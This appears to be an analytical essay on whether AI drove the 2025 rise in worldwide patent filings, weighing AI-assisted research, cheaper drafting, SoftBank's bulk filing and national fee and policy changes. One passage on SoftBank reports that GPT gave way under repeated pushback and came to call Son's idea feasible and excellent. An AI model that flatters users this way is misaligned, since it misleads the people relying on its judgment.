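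*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose shapes AlphaFold revealed for the first time with proteins whose shapes researchers already knew. Publications on the newly revealed proteins grew by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by more than 35% by 2024, according to NBER's summary, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). But Hill and Stein found no significant increase in experiments testing whether potential drugs bind to the newly revealed proteins, although those data are noisy.

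Their explanation is that once AlphaFold eased one bottleneck in drug development, another limited progress. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a drug, but a company first wants to know that the protein matters in a disease, which takes years of ordinary biology to establish. Much of the work that leads to drug patents comes after that. AlphaFold had probably led to few such patents by 2024, though it could lead to many later.

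In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that research and researchers building on AlphaFold 2 were 22.6 to 34.2% more likely to be cited by a patent than the baseline in structural biology. Other leading new methods in the field had a similar advantage, so the difference may not be due to AI. A citation also shows only that a patent referred to the research, and the applicant might have filed anyway. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, received support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the method and the report.

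The two studies seem to disagree about laboratory work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers building on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimentally determined protein structures, while Hill and Stein found that the total number hardly changed. Both findings can be true if the researchers who took up AlphaFold were already becoming more productive, or if others submitted less. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on earlier characteristics, but matching can miss things like ambition or a new grant. This is a good reason to be careful with any study that compares users of AI with non-users, including the study of American companies. WIPO reports totals, which may not rise much even if users of AI make large gains.

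### What AI could do in 2025 and what it can do now

Researchers file for an invention only after making it, and many of the 2025 applications repeated earlier ones. The AI that could have affected the 2025 count was therefore mostly what researchers had between about 2022 and mid-2025. This included specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2 and models that screened battery materials, along with chatbots that could summarise papers or help write code.

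General-purpose AI models were only beginning to prove useful in the laboratory at the end of 2025. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported on 16 December the first demonstration that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do such work. According to OpenAI, the model made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient over several rounds of experiments. The result came too late to lead to many patent applications in 2025.

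Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes connecting the model to an automated laboratory run with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Scientific American reported that this took two months and more than 36,000 tests, so AI had not removed the need for experiments, though the laboratory could run them very quickly.

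By August, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) had reported that Anthropic's Claude models designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common starting point for drugs and diagnostic tests. Anthropic reported results for 1,320 designs on 15 targets. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tested them, found that 354 (26.8%) bound and that Claude succeeded on 14 of the targets.

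OpenAI followed on 24 November with *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reported binding to all five targets tested. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the details in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. A second experiment tested redesigned binding parts of existing antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

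The 10.9% is lower than the 19% originally reported for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model available to researchers since 2023. The rates are not strictly comparable, because some targets are much harder than others. Still, expert protein designers already had a capable AI tool before 2025, and the newer general-purpose models mainly let more people do this work. If these models increase patent filings, the increase should appear in 2026 or later rather than in 2025.

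### Why applications rarely show AI's part

A patent application must name an inventor, and it is settled law that AI cannot be one. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by filing patent applications in several countries that named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court that hears patent cases held that only a natural person can be an inventor. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi) reports that the European Union and India also require human inventors.

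The DABUS cases did not stop people from patenting AI-assisted inventions. If Thaler had named himself as the inventor instead of DABUS, the applications would have looked like any others. WIPO counts an application with a human inventor as one application, regardless of how much AI contributed.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) made this position more explicit in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. It replaced guidance from February 2024 that applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI. Under the new guidance, a person who works alone with AI is the inventor if they conceived the invention, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough.

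In practice, examiners will rarely look into this. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and under the guidance it does not ask applicants whether they used AI. But if an applicant lists an AI system as an inventor, examiners should reject every claim in the application, so applicants have no incentive to credit AI.

The new guidance appeared on 28 November 2025, so it cannot have had much effect on that year's filings. Rich and Borella (2025) describe it as a change of emphasis under a new administration, because the old and new versions rest on the same court decisions. Examiners are now supposed to be more flexible, which may encourage some applicants from 2026 onwards.

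Applicants also have to consider whether a patent will hold up in court after the patent office grants it. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody, points out that the guidance does not bind the courts. A company accused of infringing a patent could argue that AI conceived the invention, and a court could then declare the patent invalid. One claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent.

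It is unclear how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted invention to count as its inventor. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) asked respondents whether the person in each of six hypothetical cases should count as the inventor. Respondents generally thought that merely prompting generative AI was not enough. They were more willing to accept someone who chose the inputs for an AI simulation to improve an existing technology. By this standard, a chemist who uses AI to screen battery materials would probably qualify, but someone who asks a chatbot for a better battery and files a patent application for its answer would not.

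The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) advised companies to document what people contributed and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. Applicants also have a financial reason for caution. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that uncertainty over who or what made an invention is a separate risk that should affect a patent's value. An applicant who volunteers that AI did much of the work may make the patent easier to challenge and reduce what a buyer will pay for it.

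Some companies may keep AI-assisted inventions as trade secrets. Nixon Peabody suggests considering this when no human inventor is clear. WIPO's count would not include those inventions. When companies do apply for patents, the best records of AI's role will be in their internal files, where their lawyers have told them to keep the prompts.

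## The view that AI makes applications cheaper to write and file

AI can also raise patent filings without anyone inventing more. Companies have more ideas than they patent, because turning an idea into an application costs thousands of dollars. If AI lowers that cost, some ideas that companies used to drop become worth patenting.

This explanation fits the timing of the 2025 figures. A new research tool can take years to produce anything patentable, but an attorney who started using a language model in May 2025 could file more applications in June, and WIPO would count them that year. It explains repeat filings less well, because a company that applies abroad for an invention it has already filed at home mostly reuses the text. AI can save little drafting in those cases, though it may help with translation.

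### How people write a patent application

Work on a patent application usually starts with an invention disclosure, a short document in which engineers explain to an attorney what they have made and how it differs from what existed before. Busy engineers tend to put this off. A language model can draft the disclosure from meeting notes and test results, along with questions for the engineer about anything missing. This help may be important because an idea that nobody writes up never reaches the attorney.

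The attorney or a specialist then searches the prior art. Searches by keyword and patent class miss documents that describe the same thing in other words. A language model can search by meaning, read documents in foreign languages and compare the invention feature by feature with the closest documents. Models sometimes misreport what a document contains, so someone still has to read the important documents. Better searching can reduce filings, because it reveals that some ideas are old before anyone pays to file an application.

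The claims come next. These are the numbered sentences that define what the patent's owner can stop others from doing. Someone infringes a claim only by using every element in it. A claim with few elements therefore covers more products, but it is also more likely to cover something that already exists. Attorneys write some broad claims and some narrow ones to fall back on.

Suppose an engineer has invented a plant pot that waters itself. The main claim might read:

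> A plant pot comprising a water reservoir, a sensor that measures soil moisture, and a valve that releases water from the reservoir when the measured moisture falls below a threshold.

Given that sentence, a model can propose variants in seconds:

- a narrower claim, in which the threshold depends on the species of plant
- another narrow claim, in which the valve stays closed if the weather forecast predicts rain
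- a method claim, which covers the steps of measuring the moisture and releasing the water
- a broader claim, in which any device that delivers water replaces the valve, so that a pump would also infringe

These variants raise the number of applications only if the company files them separately, for instance because the rain forecast feature looks like a separate invention. All of them could go into one application, which WIPO counts once. Fees also discourage very long lists of claims. In 2025 the USPTO charged large companies $200 for each claim beyond the twentieth, and $600 for each independent claim (one that does not refer back to another) beyond the third.

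The description is the longest part of a patent application and usually takes the most hours. It has to explain the invention well enough for a specialist to make it and support every claim. Language models are well suited to this because much of the work is restating the claims at greater length, describing alternatives and keeping the names of parts consistent. By 2021, before ChatGPT, at least one American product could already generate a description and flowcharts from a method claim. Newer models can handle much more varied inventions, but they can also add technical details that are plausible and wrong. The attorney has to catch these before filing, because the rules generally bar applicants from adding new technical content afterwards.

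An AI model can easily produce a flowchart or block diagram from text, but mechanical drawings are harder because the shapes and reference numbers have to match from one view to the next. Filing consists of forms and payments, which ordinary software already handles, so AI can do little to make it cheaper.

### What an application costs and how much AI could save

Surveys by the American Intellectual Property Law Association have put the typical charge for preparing a US patent application at very roughly $7,000 to $12,000, depending on the invention. In 2025 the USPTO charged a large company another $2,000 for filing, search and examination. Small companies paid about 60% less.

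There is little good evidence on how much drafting time AI saves. Vendors of drafting software advertise large savings, but they choose their own examples. The most useful experiment is on general legal work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students four writing tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 cut the time by about 12% to 32%, with the largest saving on drafting a contract. Patent applications are longer and more repetitive than contracts, which should increase the saving, but they also contain more technical detail to check. Models had improved considerably by 2025, so a saving of 30% seems a reasonable guess for that year, and it could easily be higher for an attorney skilled with the tools.

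Suppose a company with a modest invention thinks an application would be worth $10,000, after allowing for the chance that the patent office refuses it. The attorney normally charges $9,000.

| | Attorney's charge | Official fees | Total | Worth filing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $9,000 | $2,000 | $11,000 | No |
| AI saves 30%, attorney passes on a third of the saving | $8,100 | $2,000 | $10,100 | No |
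| AI saves 30%, attorney passes on all of it | $6,300 | $2,000 | $8,300 | Yes |
| Company drafts with AI and pays only for a quick review | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 | Yes |

Because of official fees, this company would not apply for an idea worth less than $2,000 even if drafting were free. The fees also mean that a 30% cut in drafting costs reduces the total by only about 25%. Later fees include a $1,290 issue fee and $14,470 in renewal fees over a patent's full life, at the USPTO's 2025 rates for large companies. But an applicant can drop out before those are due, so they do more to limit the number of patents than the number of applications.

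The outcome in the example depends on whether the attorney passes on the saving, and attorneys have a reason not to. They often quote a fixed price per application, so a faster draft increases their margin. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, however, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the hours they work, and an unchanged fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI has done most of the job. Large companies can also bargain for lower fees or have their own staff write the drafts. I expect clients to get some of the saving quickly and more of it over several years, as contracts come up for renewal.

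In *On the Price Elasticity of Demand for Patents* (2012), de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie estimated a fee elasticity of about –0.3 at the European, American and Japanese patent offices, meaning that a 10% fall in fees goes with about 3% more applications. The estimate covers only official fees, and applicants may respond differently to attorneys' charges, but it gives a rough idea of how much filings respond to price.

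If attorneys used AI on a quarter of the world's applications in 2025, saved 30% of the drafting cost and passed on half of the saving, the total cost of those applications would fall by about 12% at the prices in the example. Clients would file about 3.7% more of them, which would add about 0.9% to the world total, or some 34,000 applications. That is close to the 40,000 or so by which growth in 2025 exceeded its usual rate. Every input except the elasticity is a guess, and the close match is luck. Still, the calculation suggests that cheaper drafting could plausibly account for the unusual part of the growth. It could hardly account for the full 6%, which would require costs to fall by 20% in one year for every applicant in the world.

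### Names, logos and product designs

A trademark application requires very little drafting. The applicant supplies a name or logo, a list of goods and services and some personal details. AI can help most before the applicant fills it in, by suggesting names and checking whether they are available.

A chatbot can produce 500 names for a coffee brand in a minute, but the company needs only one. Name generators raise trademark filings mainly if businesses apply for several names before choosing one, as drug companies sometimes do, or if the generators make it easier to launch a brand. AI tools can also search for earlier marks that customers might confuse with the new one, comparing names by sound and meaning as well as spelling, and logos by appearance. These clearance searches could raise or lower filings, since a cheap search may give a small business the confidence to apply or may reveal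 a conflict before it pays the filing fee.

AI could affect WIPO's figures most directly when applicants choose classes, because WIPO counts classes. An applicant who asks a model how to protect a coffee brand may well get suggestions to cover clothing, mugs and an app too. Applicants have to pay for the added classes. In 2025 the USPTO charged $350 per class, plus $200 per class if applicants wrote their own description of the goods instead of picking from its list. The European Union's office charged €850 for an application with one class but only €50 for a second, so adding a second class there was cheap. But classes and applications grew almost equally, which suggests that any effect of AI on the number of classes was small in 2025.

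The design count fell, even though designs ought to be the clearest case of AI increasing filings. An image generator can turn one sketch of a chair into 40 different chairs in an afternoon, and WIPO would count all 40 if they were filed.

Part of the reason may be that registering variants has always cost more than generating them. From May 2025 the European Union's office charged €350 for the first design in an application and €125 for each further one, so registering all 40 chairs would cost €5,225. In the United States, official fees for a single design application came to $1,300 for a large company. Registering every variant would also add little protection in the European Union, because a registration there already covers other designs that give an informed user the same overall impression. Variants that differ enough to need their own registration are worth paying for only if the company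 might sell them or a competitor might copy them. Applicants also need consistent images of the same object from several angles, which image generators often failed to produce.

Design filings might have fallen further without AI, but the fall is still awkward for this explanation, since designs are where generation became cheapest.

### SoftBank's mass filing

SoftBank is the best-known example of a company that suddenly filed thousands of patent applications during the generative AI boom. Its 2,985 generative AI patent families make up about 5% of the roughly 56,000 published worldwide in 2024 and 2025, based on totals in IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026). WIPO links the surge to SoftBank's strategic turn towards AI, including its investment in data centres. Another explanation is that SoftBank collected an enormous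 number of ideas and filed applications for many of them.

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, described the beginning of this trend at a shareholder meeting on 21 June 2023, transcribed in SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023). He said he had come up with 630 inventions since the previous October, two to three a day, and expected to reach nearly 1,000 within the year. He thought most of them were poor. Five patent firms were working in parallel just on his inventions. When he photographed a page of his notebook in the middle of the night, his office staff, who worked in three shifts, replied within five minutes and started the paperwork. He planned to keep some of the inventions secret rather than patent them.

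SoftBank had also just held a contest for employees' ideas on using generative AI, with ¥25 million in prizes. Employees submitted 52,000 ideas in ten days.

The effect on Japanese patent statistics was large. The Japan Patent Office's *令和７年度簡易型技術動向調査「ビジネス関連発明」調査報告書* counts patent applications whose main subject is the use of computers in business. These applications rose from 9,620 in 2022 to 17,122 in 2023. SoftBank filed 1,141 of them from 2015 to 2019 and 9,317 from 2020 to 2023.

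The survey does not give SoftBank's figure for 2023 alone, but it can be estimated. If SoftBank kept to its earlier pace of about 230 applications a year until 2022, it filed about 8,600 in 2023. If it filed at twice that pace until 2022, it still filed about 7,900 in 2023. Either way, SoftBank accounts for roughly the whole national increase of 7,500. The Japan Patent Office attributes the increase to the spread of generative AI, and gives the same explanation for AI-related applications in *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026). This is probably true in a sense, but it suggests a change across Japanese industry, and most of the increase may have come from SoftBank.

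The office classed 2,434 of these 9,317 applications, or about 26%, as AI-related. WIPO's total for SoftBank is higher, probably because WIPO included applications outside the business class and used a different search.

The timing fits the employee contest. The office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, so the generative AI applications that SoftBank filed in 2023 and the office published in 2025 must mostly date from July 2023 or later, just after the contest closed. If all 8,600 came from the contest, SoftBank filed on about one idea in six. The actual share would be lower, because some applications must have come from Son or from ordinary research.

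### Whether AI wrote SoftBank's applications

There is no public evidence that AI drafted these applications. Son told shareholders that he used GPT every day to argue about ideas. In one case, an objection in GPT's replies was that his plan needed an impossible amount of computing power. He answered each objection, and after more than ten rounds the replies described the idea as feasible and excellent. Chatbots of that period often shifted to agreement when users pushed back, so this is weak evidence that the idea was good. Son said patent firms did the filing, and they may have used AI.

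A rich company could have written 8,600 applications by hand. If each one took an attorney 25 hours, the work would take 215,000 hours, or about 240 attorneys working full time for half a year, and Japan has more than 11,000 patent attorneys. But that would have been a strange way to spend the money, and software available in Japan by 2022 could already turn an inventor's notes into a draft within minutes, so some use of AI or of standard templates seems likely.

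The rules of a later SoftBank contest for students give a better idea of the method, though they may differ from the 2023 rules for employees (SoftBank, 2025). The contest ran from August to October 2025, with no limit on entries. Entrants handed over their rights, including the right to apply for a patent, in return for a third of any profit from licensing or selling it. SoftBank could add its own examples to the application to strengthen the patent, and the inventor would not review the text. The rules allow SoftBank to use generative AI to summarise entries and help with the first round of judging, but do not mention using it to draft applications. A process that starts with a short description and leaves the rest to the company would be easy to automate.

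Japanese fees made the strategy cheap. An application cost ¥14,000, about $100 at the time, and the applicant then had three years to decide whether to request examination, which cost ¥138,000 plus ¥4,000 per claim. Filing 8,600 applications would cost SoftBank about ¥120 million in official fees, or less than $1 million. Having them all examined, at ten claims each, would cost around $11 million. SoftBank could therefore file first and work out later which ideas were good. In the United States, where a large company pays for search and examination at the start, the same number of applications would have cost about $17 million.

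It is too early to know how many of SoftBank's applications will become patents. By late August 2025, the Japanese office had granted 3,172 and refused 505 of the 17,122 business-related applications from 2023. Most of the other 13,400 or so were still pending, and the office does not report SoftBank's separately. SoftBank has shown little interest in protecting the ideas abroad. It had 9,686 business-related patent families from 2020 to 2023, the third most in the world, but it was not in the top ten for families filed internationally. The tenth-ranked applicant had 587, so at most about 6% of SoftBank's families were international.

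WIPO counted these applications in its 2023 total, but a few companies could raise a later year's total in the same way. About five companies filing on SoftBank's scale for the first time would have been enough to add the extra 40,000 applications of 2025. AI drafting makes filing on that scale affordable for companies without SoftBank's money, at least in countries with low filing fees.

### Quality, secrecy and weak applications

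Many companies will not want to copy SoftBank, and a patent department may instead use the hours that AI saves to write better applications, with more examples and stronger fallback claims, while filing the same number as before. This would be sensible for a drug company, which can depend on a handful of patents for most of its income. Companies are less likely to make this choice if they reward staff for the number of applications they file, or want a large portfolio to trade with competitors. A department with a fixed budget might also prefer to spend the savings on more applications rather than give the money back.

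Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, or at least was in 2025. An invention has to be new when the applicant files, so attorneys are reluctant to paste an unfiled one into a service whose provider might store it or train on it. The American Bar Association's guidance requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. Son complained in 2023 that some companies had banned GPT, and thought those companies would be left behind. Since then, providers have offered business contracts that rule out training on customers' data, and companies can run open models on their own machines. In the bar association's technology surveys, about 30% of respondents said they used AI tools in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those figures cover lawyers of all kinds and many uses besides drafting, but they suggest that caution slowed adoption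 without stopping it.

Poor drafts might also discourage people from filing, since an applicant who saves $3,000 on drafting and is then refused the patent has not saved anything. But the patent office usually takes a year or more to refuse an application, and WIPO has counted it by then. Weak applications can therefore keep the total high for some time before refusals deter applicants.

Japan has had a similar surge in applications before. After an American court ruled in 1998 that business methods could be patented, Japanese applications whose main subject was business computing rose from 2,511 in 1999 to 11,540 in 2000. The Japan Patent Office eventually granted only 834 of the applications from 2000, or 13% of those it decided. Filings then fell almost every year until 2011, when there were 3,268.

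## The view that national policy, fees and business conditions explain the rise

Japan's surge in business patents in 2000 followed a court ruling and came years before language models could write applications. Changes in rules, fees and subsidies can also affect the world total. In 2019, patent applications worldwide fell 3% because Chinese residents filed fewer, while applications in the rest of the world rose 2.3%, according to a WIPO release reposted by IIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. WIPO has since placed that fall at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the pandemic had barely begun when 2019 ended. This is a reason to treat WIPO's passing remarks about causes, including those about AI, with some caution.

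WIPO also reported growth close to that of 2025 in 2018, when applications rose 5.2%. Although applicants in every large economy could use language models in 2025, growth that year was very uneven. Four Asian countries accounted for over 90% of the net increase, while applicants in the United States and Germany filed fewer applications than the year before. Such large differences between countries suggest national causes.

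### Which countries supplied the extra applications

Indian applicants filed 105,163 patent applications in 2025, up 37.5% from 2024, Xinhua reported. That implies about 76,500 applications in 2024 and an increase of about 28,700, roughly 13% of the world increase of 220,000.

The table applies the same method to the other large countries of origin, using the figures WIPO published for 2024 and those Xinhua reported for 2025. For China, those figures are rounded to 1.8 million and 1.9 million, so the actual increase could be anywhere from about zero to 200,000. The China row therefore uses exact figures from the Chinese patent office's yearbook, as given in China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*. These cover only Chinese applicants' filings in China, which make up over 90% of their total.

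| Origin | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Growth | Share of world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (home filings only) | 1,672,001 | 1,774,890 | +102,889 | +6.2% | 47% |
| Japan | 419,132 | 466,301 | +47,169 | +11.3% | 21% |
| India | about 76,500 | 105,163 | +28,700 | +37.5% | 13% |
| South Korea | 295,722 | 319,210 | +23,488 | +7.9% | 11% |
| Germany | 133,485 | 132,714 | –771 | –0.6% | about 0% |
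| United States | 501,831 | 489,766 | –12,065 | –2.4% | –5% |
| Everything else | | | about +31,000 | | 14% |

The last row is the rest of the 220,000, including smaller countries, Chinese applicants' filings abroad and applications whose origin the receiving office did not report.

Chinese applicants contributed the most to growth, but they do not explain why it sped up. WIPO credited them with at least 153,072 additional applications in 2024, and their contribution fell by about a third in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the yearly increase rose from 4,533 to 47,169 in Japan, from 12,274 to 28,700 in India and from 7,523 to 23,488 in South Korea. The three countries' combined increase was about 75,000 applications larger in 2025 than in 2024, which more than offset the slowdown in China. A policy explanation of the acceleration therefore has to account for the larger increases in these three countries,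 especially Japan.

Tang introduced the 2025 figures by saying that geopolitical and economic uncertainty had increased that year. This counts against a general economic boom, which would be the simplest explanation for the rise other than AI.

### India's universities

India's growth began well before generative AI. According to WIPO, 2024 was the sixth year in a row in which Indian applicants' filings grew by more than 10%. Universities and colleges supplied much of the later growth. *India's IP Surge*, published by The India Forum, reports that their applications rose from 11,150 in the financial year 2020–21 to 45,776 in 2024–25.

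The main policy change in between was an 80% cut in patent fees for educational institutions, public or private. The government announced it in August 2021, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk reported in *Indian Government offers a 80% fee reduction in patent registration costs* (2021). The Probe, an Indian news site, dates the cut itself to September. Start-ups had had a similar discount since 2016.

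Abhay Jere, vice-chairman of the regulator for technical education, told Education Times that fees had deterred many institutions before then. The article, reposted by AIKTC Central Library (2025), puts the cost then at around ₹28,000, or about $380. That equals the official charges for a large applicant, ₹8,000 to file and ₹20,000 for examination. An 80% cut brings the total to ₹5,600. A university that files but never requests examination pays ₹1,600, less than $20.

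India's official university ranking gives marks for published patent applications as well as granted patents, ThePrint reports. Publication is automatic, so universities can earn marks for applications that have no chance of being granted. The government has also offered institutes and start-ups faster examination, and since December 2021 it has run more than 9,500 awareness programmes that reached over 2.5 million students and staff.

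The results suggest that universities are competing to file patent applications. 360info puts the success rate of two prolific private universities, Lovely Professional University and Galgotias, at 0 to 3%. This may understate their eventual success, since many of their applications may still be pending, but a university that mainly wanted enforceable patents would probably have changed how it files by now.

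Jere's counts differ considerably from The India Forum's. He gives 829 applications from higher education in 2020 and 33,674 in 2024–25. The gap for 2020 is too large to be explained by the use of different 12-month periods, so the two sources must define higher education applicants differently. However, both show an increase of 33,000 to 35,000 applications over the period, which is the relevant figure here.

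These incentives could explain most of India's jump in 2025 even though they were several years old. The India Forum's figures imply that universities' applications grew by about 42% a year. Another year at that rate would add around 19,000 applications, or two-thirds of India's increase of 28,700. National growth would also speed up without any new cause, because a group growing at 42% raises the total more when it makes up half of it than when it made up a quarter. The calculation mixes financial and calendar years, and the 42% growth may not have continued. Still, universities' applications had been growing faster, on average, than India's 37.5% since before ChatGPT, which makes it harder to attribute the national rise to AI.

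### China's subsidies and targets

China's 6.2% growth in 2025 needs no special explanation. According to the yearbook, Chinese applicants' filings at home grew by an average of 5.7% a year between 2020 and 2025. China supplied nearly half of the world's increase because it files nearly half of the world's applications and its filings kept growing at about their usual rate.

The cause of the usual pace is harder to identify. Local governments paid people to file for years, and those subsidies would be the obvious explanation if they had not been phased out. In January 2021 the national patent office ordered an end to subsidies for applications by 30 June of that year and for granted patents by 2025, according to China IP Law Update. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reported that local governments had to cut the remaining payments by at least 25 percentage points a year.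 Withdrawing subsidies should reduce filings. Applicants could have rushed to file before the payments stopped, but an application filed in 2025 would rarely have become a patent in time, so any rush should have come earlier.

Other incentives remained. The legal scholar Taorui Guan describes a Chinese system that ties patents to government purchasing, tax measures and regulatory advantages as well as subsidies. For instance, a company needs intellectual property to qualify as a high-technology enterprise, which lowers its corporate income tax rate from 25% to 15%. This gives a small manufacturer a reason to patent something even if no competitor would copy it. It would also help explain why so few Chinese inventions are patented elsewhere. WIPO found that 96.7% of patent families from China between 2020 and 2022 were filed at only one office.

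The government also changed its target, which now counts high-value patents per 10,000 people instead of all patents. The law firm Schwegman, Lundberg & Woessner lists this change among the likely reasons Chinese grants fell in 2025. The target for that year was 12, and China had passed it by mid-2024. Only granted patents count towards the target, so it gave little reason to file more in 2025.

The best non-AI explanation for China's increase may be that applicants switched to full patents from utility models, which WIPO leaves out of its patent figures. A utility model is a cheaper, shorter-lived right for modest technical improvements, and the Chinese office traditionally granted it after checking little more than the paperwork. Chinese applicants filed 3,178,314 utility model applications in 2024 and 2,643,090 in 2025, about 535,000 fewer. If one in five of those missing applications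 was filed for a full patent instead, the switch would account for the entire Chinese increase in the table.

Applicants had reasons to switch from utility models to patents. National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) links a 27% fall in utility model grants to a new examination system for them and a campaign against irregular filings. Examination removes some of a utility model's advantage over a patent. Nobody has shown how many applicants switched, though. Chinese applicants often file for a utility model and a patent on the same invention on the same day, and dropping the utility model would lower the utility model count without raising the patent count.

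Adding patents and utility models together gives a very different picture of 2025. Chinese applicants' combined filings at home fell by about 432,000, or 9%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI drafting drove China's numbers, because AI should make applications for modest inventions at least as easy to write as those for important ones. Stricter rules may have hidden an effect of AI, but in that case the rules had the larger effect.

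Competition between companies probably matters too, at home and increasingly abroad. Chinese applicants' international applications under the PCT rose 5.3% in 2025, to 73,718, according to WIPO. World IP Review's *Behind the numbers* (2026) attributes such filings to Chinese companies expanding into foreign markets. Chris Li, who wrote it, works for a convention that hopes to sell foreign law firms access to those companies, so he has an interest in promoting this explanation. It is still plausible, but it would explain an increase of only a few thousand applications.

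### Japan and South Korea

The policy explanation is weakest for Japan, whose applicants filed 47,169 more applications in 2025 than in 2024, after years of little growth. Almost all of the increase must have come from domestic filings, because Japanese filings in China fell from 45,201 to 43,802 and Japan's PCT applications fell 1%. Japanese applicants filed about 237,000 applications at home in 2024, so domestic filings probably grew by around 20% in 2025.

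The Japan Patent Office's annual report, as covered by the newspaper Nikkei in August 2026, describes the opposite trend. Applications in Japan fell from about 420,000 in 2005 to 300,000 in 2024, and rose just 2% in 2024. Koichi Sumikura, a professor at Japan's National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, told the newspaper that companies had begun to concentrate on high-quality applications and that filing fewer was not entirely a bad thing. This is a sensible explanation of the 20-year decline, but it makes the jump in 2025 more puzzling, because companies that focus on quality do not usually file 20% more applications.

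One Japanese policy does fit the timing of the rise, but it seems unlikely to have produced tens of thousands of applications in nine months. From April 2025, companies could deduct 30% of their qualifying income from licensing or selling certain patents, if they did the research in Japan and acquired the patent after March 2024. The deduction does not cover income from selling products, and most companies use their patents to protect products.

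Bulk filing by a few companies, like SoftBank's in 2023, would fit the numbers better. About 8,000 applications, roughly SoftBank's total that year, would account for a sixth of the increase. Such filing would be a business decision rather than a national policy, and enthusiasm for AI motivated SoftBank's.

South Korea's rise of 7.9% is less extreme. Its applicants had been filing more for years, and they increased their filings both at home and abroad. Their PCT applications rose 4.9% in 2025 and their patent applications in China rose 8.2%, to 22,774. Foreign applications are expensive, so the increase looks more like ordinary business expansion than a response to domestic incentives.

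Changes in South Korea's public research budget could explain part of the rise of 23,488, but probably not most of it. The government cut the budget by about 15% in 2024 and restored most of the cut in 2025, which gave universities and public institutes a reason to file less in one year and more in the next. But companies pay for over three-quarters of Korean research, and research usually takes longer than a few months to yield an invention.

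### The American fee increase

The United States raised its patent fees on 19 January 2025, two months after publishing the new rates. The combined filing, search and examination fees for a large company rose from $1,820 to $2,000. The USPTO also introduced surcharges of $2,700 or $4,000 for some late continuations, which are follow-up applications that rely on an earlier application's filing date. Anyone planning such an application had a strong reason to file it before the fees changed.

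A rush of that kind would lower growth in 2025 by moving applications into December 2024, which raises the 2024 total and reduces the 2025 one. Applications moved from February to early January stay within 2025 and do not affect annual growth. There is little sign of a large rush, since the USPTO received only 0.8% more applications in 2024 than in 2023, or about 4,800. But even 4,800 applications brought forward from 2025 would reduce the measured change between 2024 and 2025 by about 9,600.

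The higher fees may also have put some applicants off for good. Americans file about 270,000 applications a year at home, and at de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie's elasticity of –0.3, the increase would reduce that number by roughly 8,000.

Higher US fees cannot explain why Americans also filed less abroad. Their applications in China fell by 2,841 in 2025, nearly a quarter of the total American decline, and their PCT applications fell 3%. American filings worldwide had already dropped 3.7% in 2024, mostly because of fewer applications abroad. The fee increase therefore probably deepened an existing decline. It explains none of the 6% worldwide rise. Because American filings fell, filings from the rest of the world must have grown slightly faster than that.

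### Why trademarks recovered and designs fell

WIPO attributes the trademark recovery to renewed business activity, which is probably enough to explain it. Filings in 2025 were 5.4% above their pre-pandemic level, which is growth of less than 1% a year over six years, so 2025 looks like a return to a slow upward trend.

The recovery in trademark filings probably depended on China. The 4.1% rise in 2025 amounts to about 625,000 more classes. Applicants in Brazil, India and Russia filed more in 2024, but the same growth rates in 2025 would have added only about 100,000 classes in total. Applicants in China accounted for around 7.3 million of the 15.2 million classes in 2024, when their filings fell 1.5%, according to WIPO's *Trademarks*. If their filings had stayed flat in 2025, everyone else's would have had to grow by about 8%, which seems unlikely in a year with so much economic uncertainty.

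Large exporters do not seem to have led the rise. Seven of the ten countries that make most use of WIPO's international trademark system filed fewer applications through it in 2025, according to a WIPO release carried by eTrade for all, a United Nations partnership on digital trade. Chinese applicants' filings in that system fell 4.9%. The growth must have come mainly from applications made directly to national and regional offices, such as the Chinese applications that raised Germany's total.

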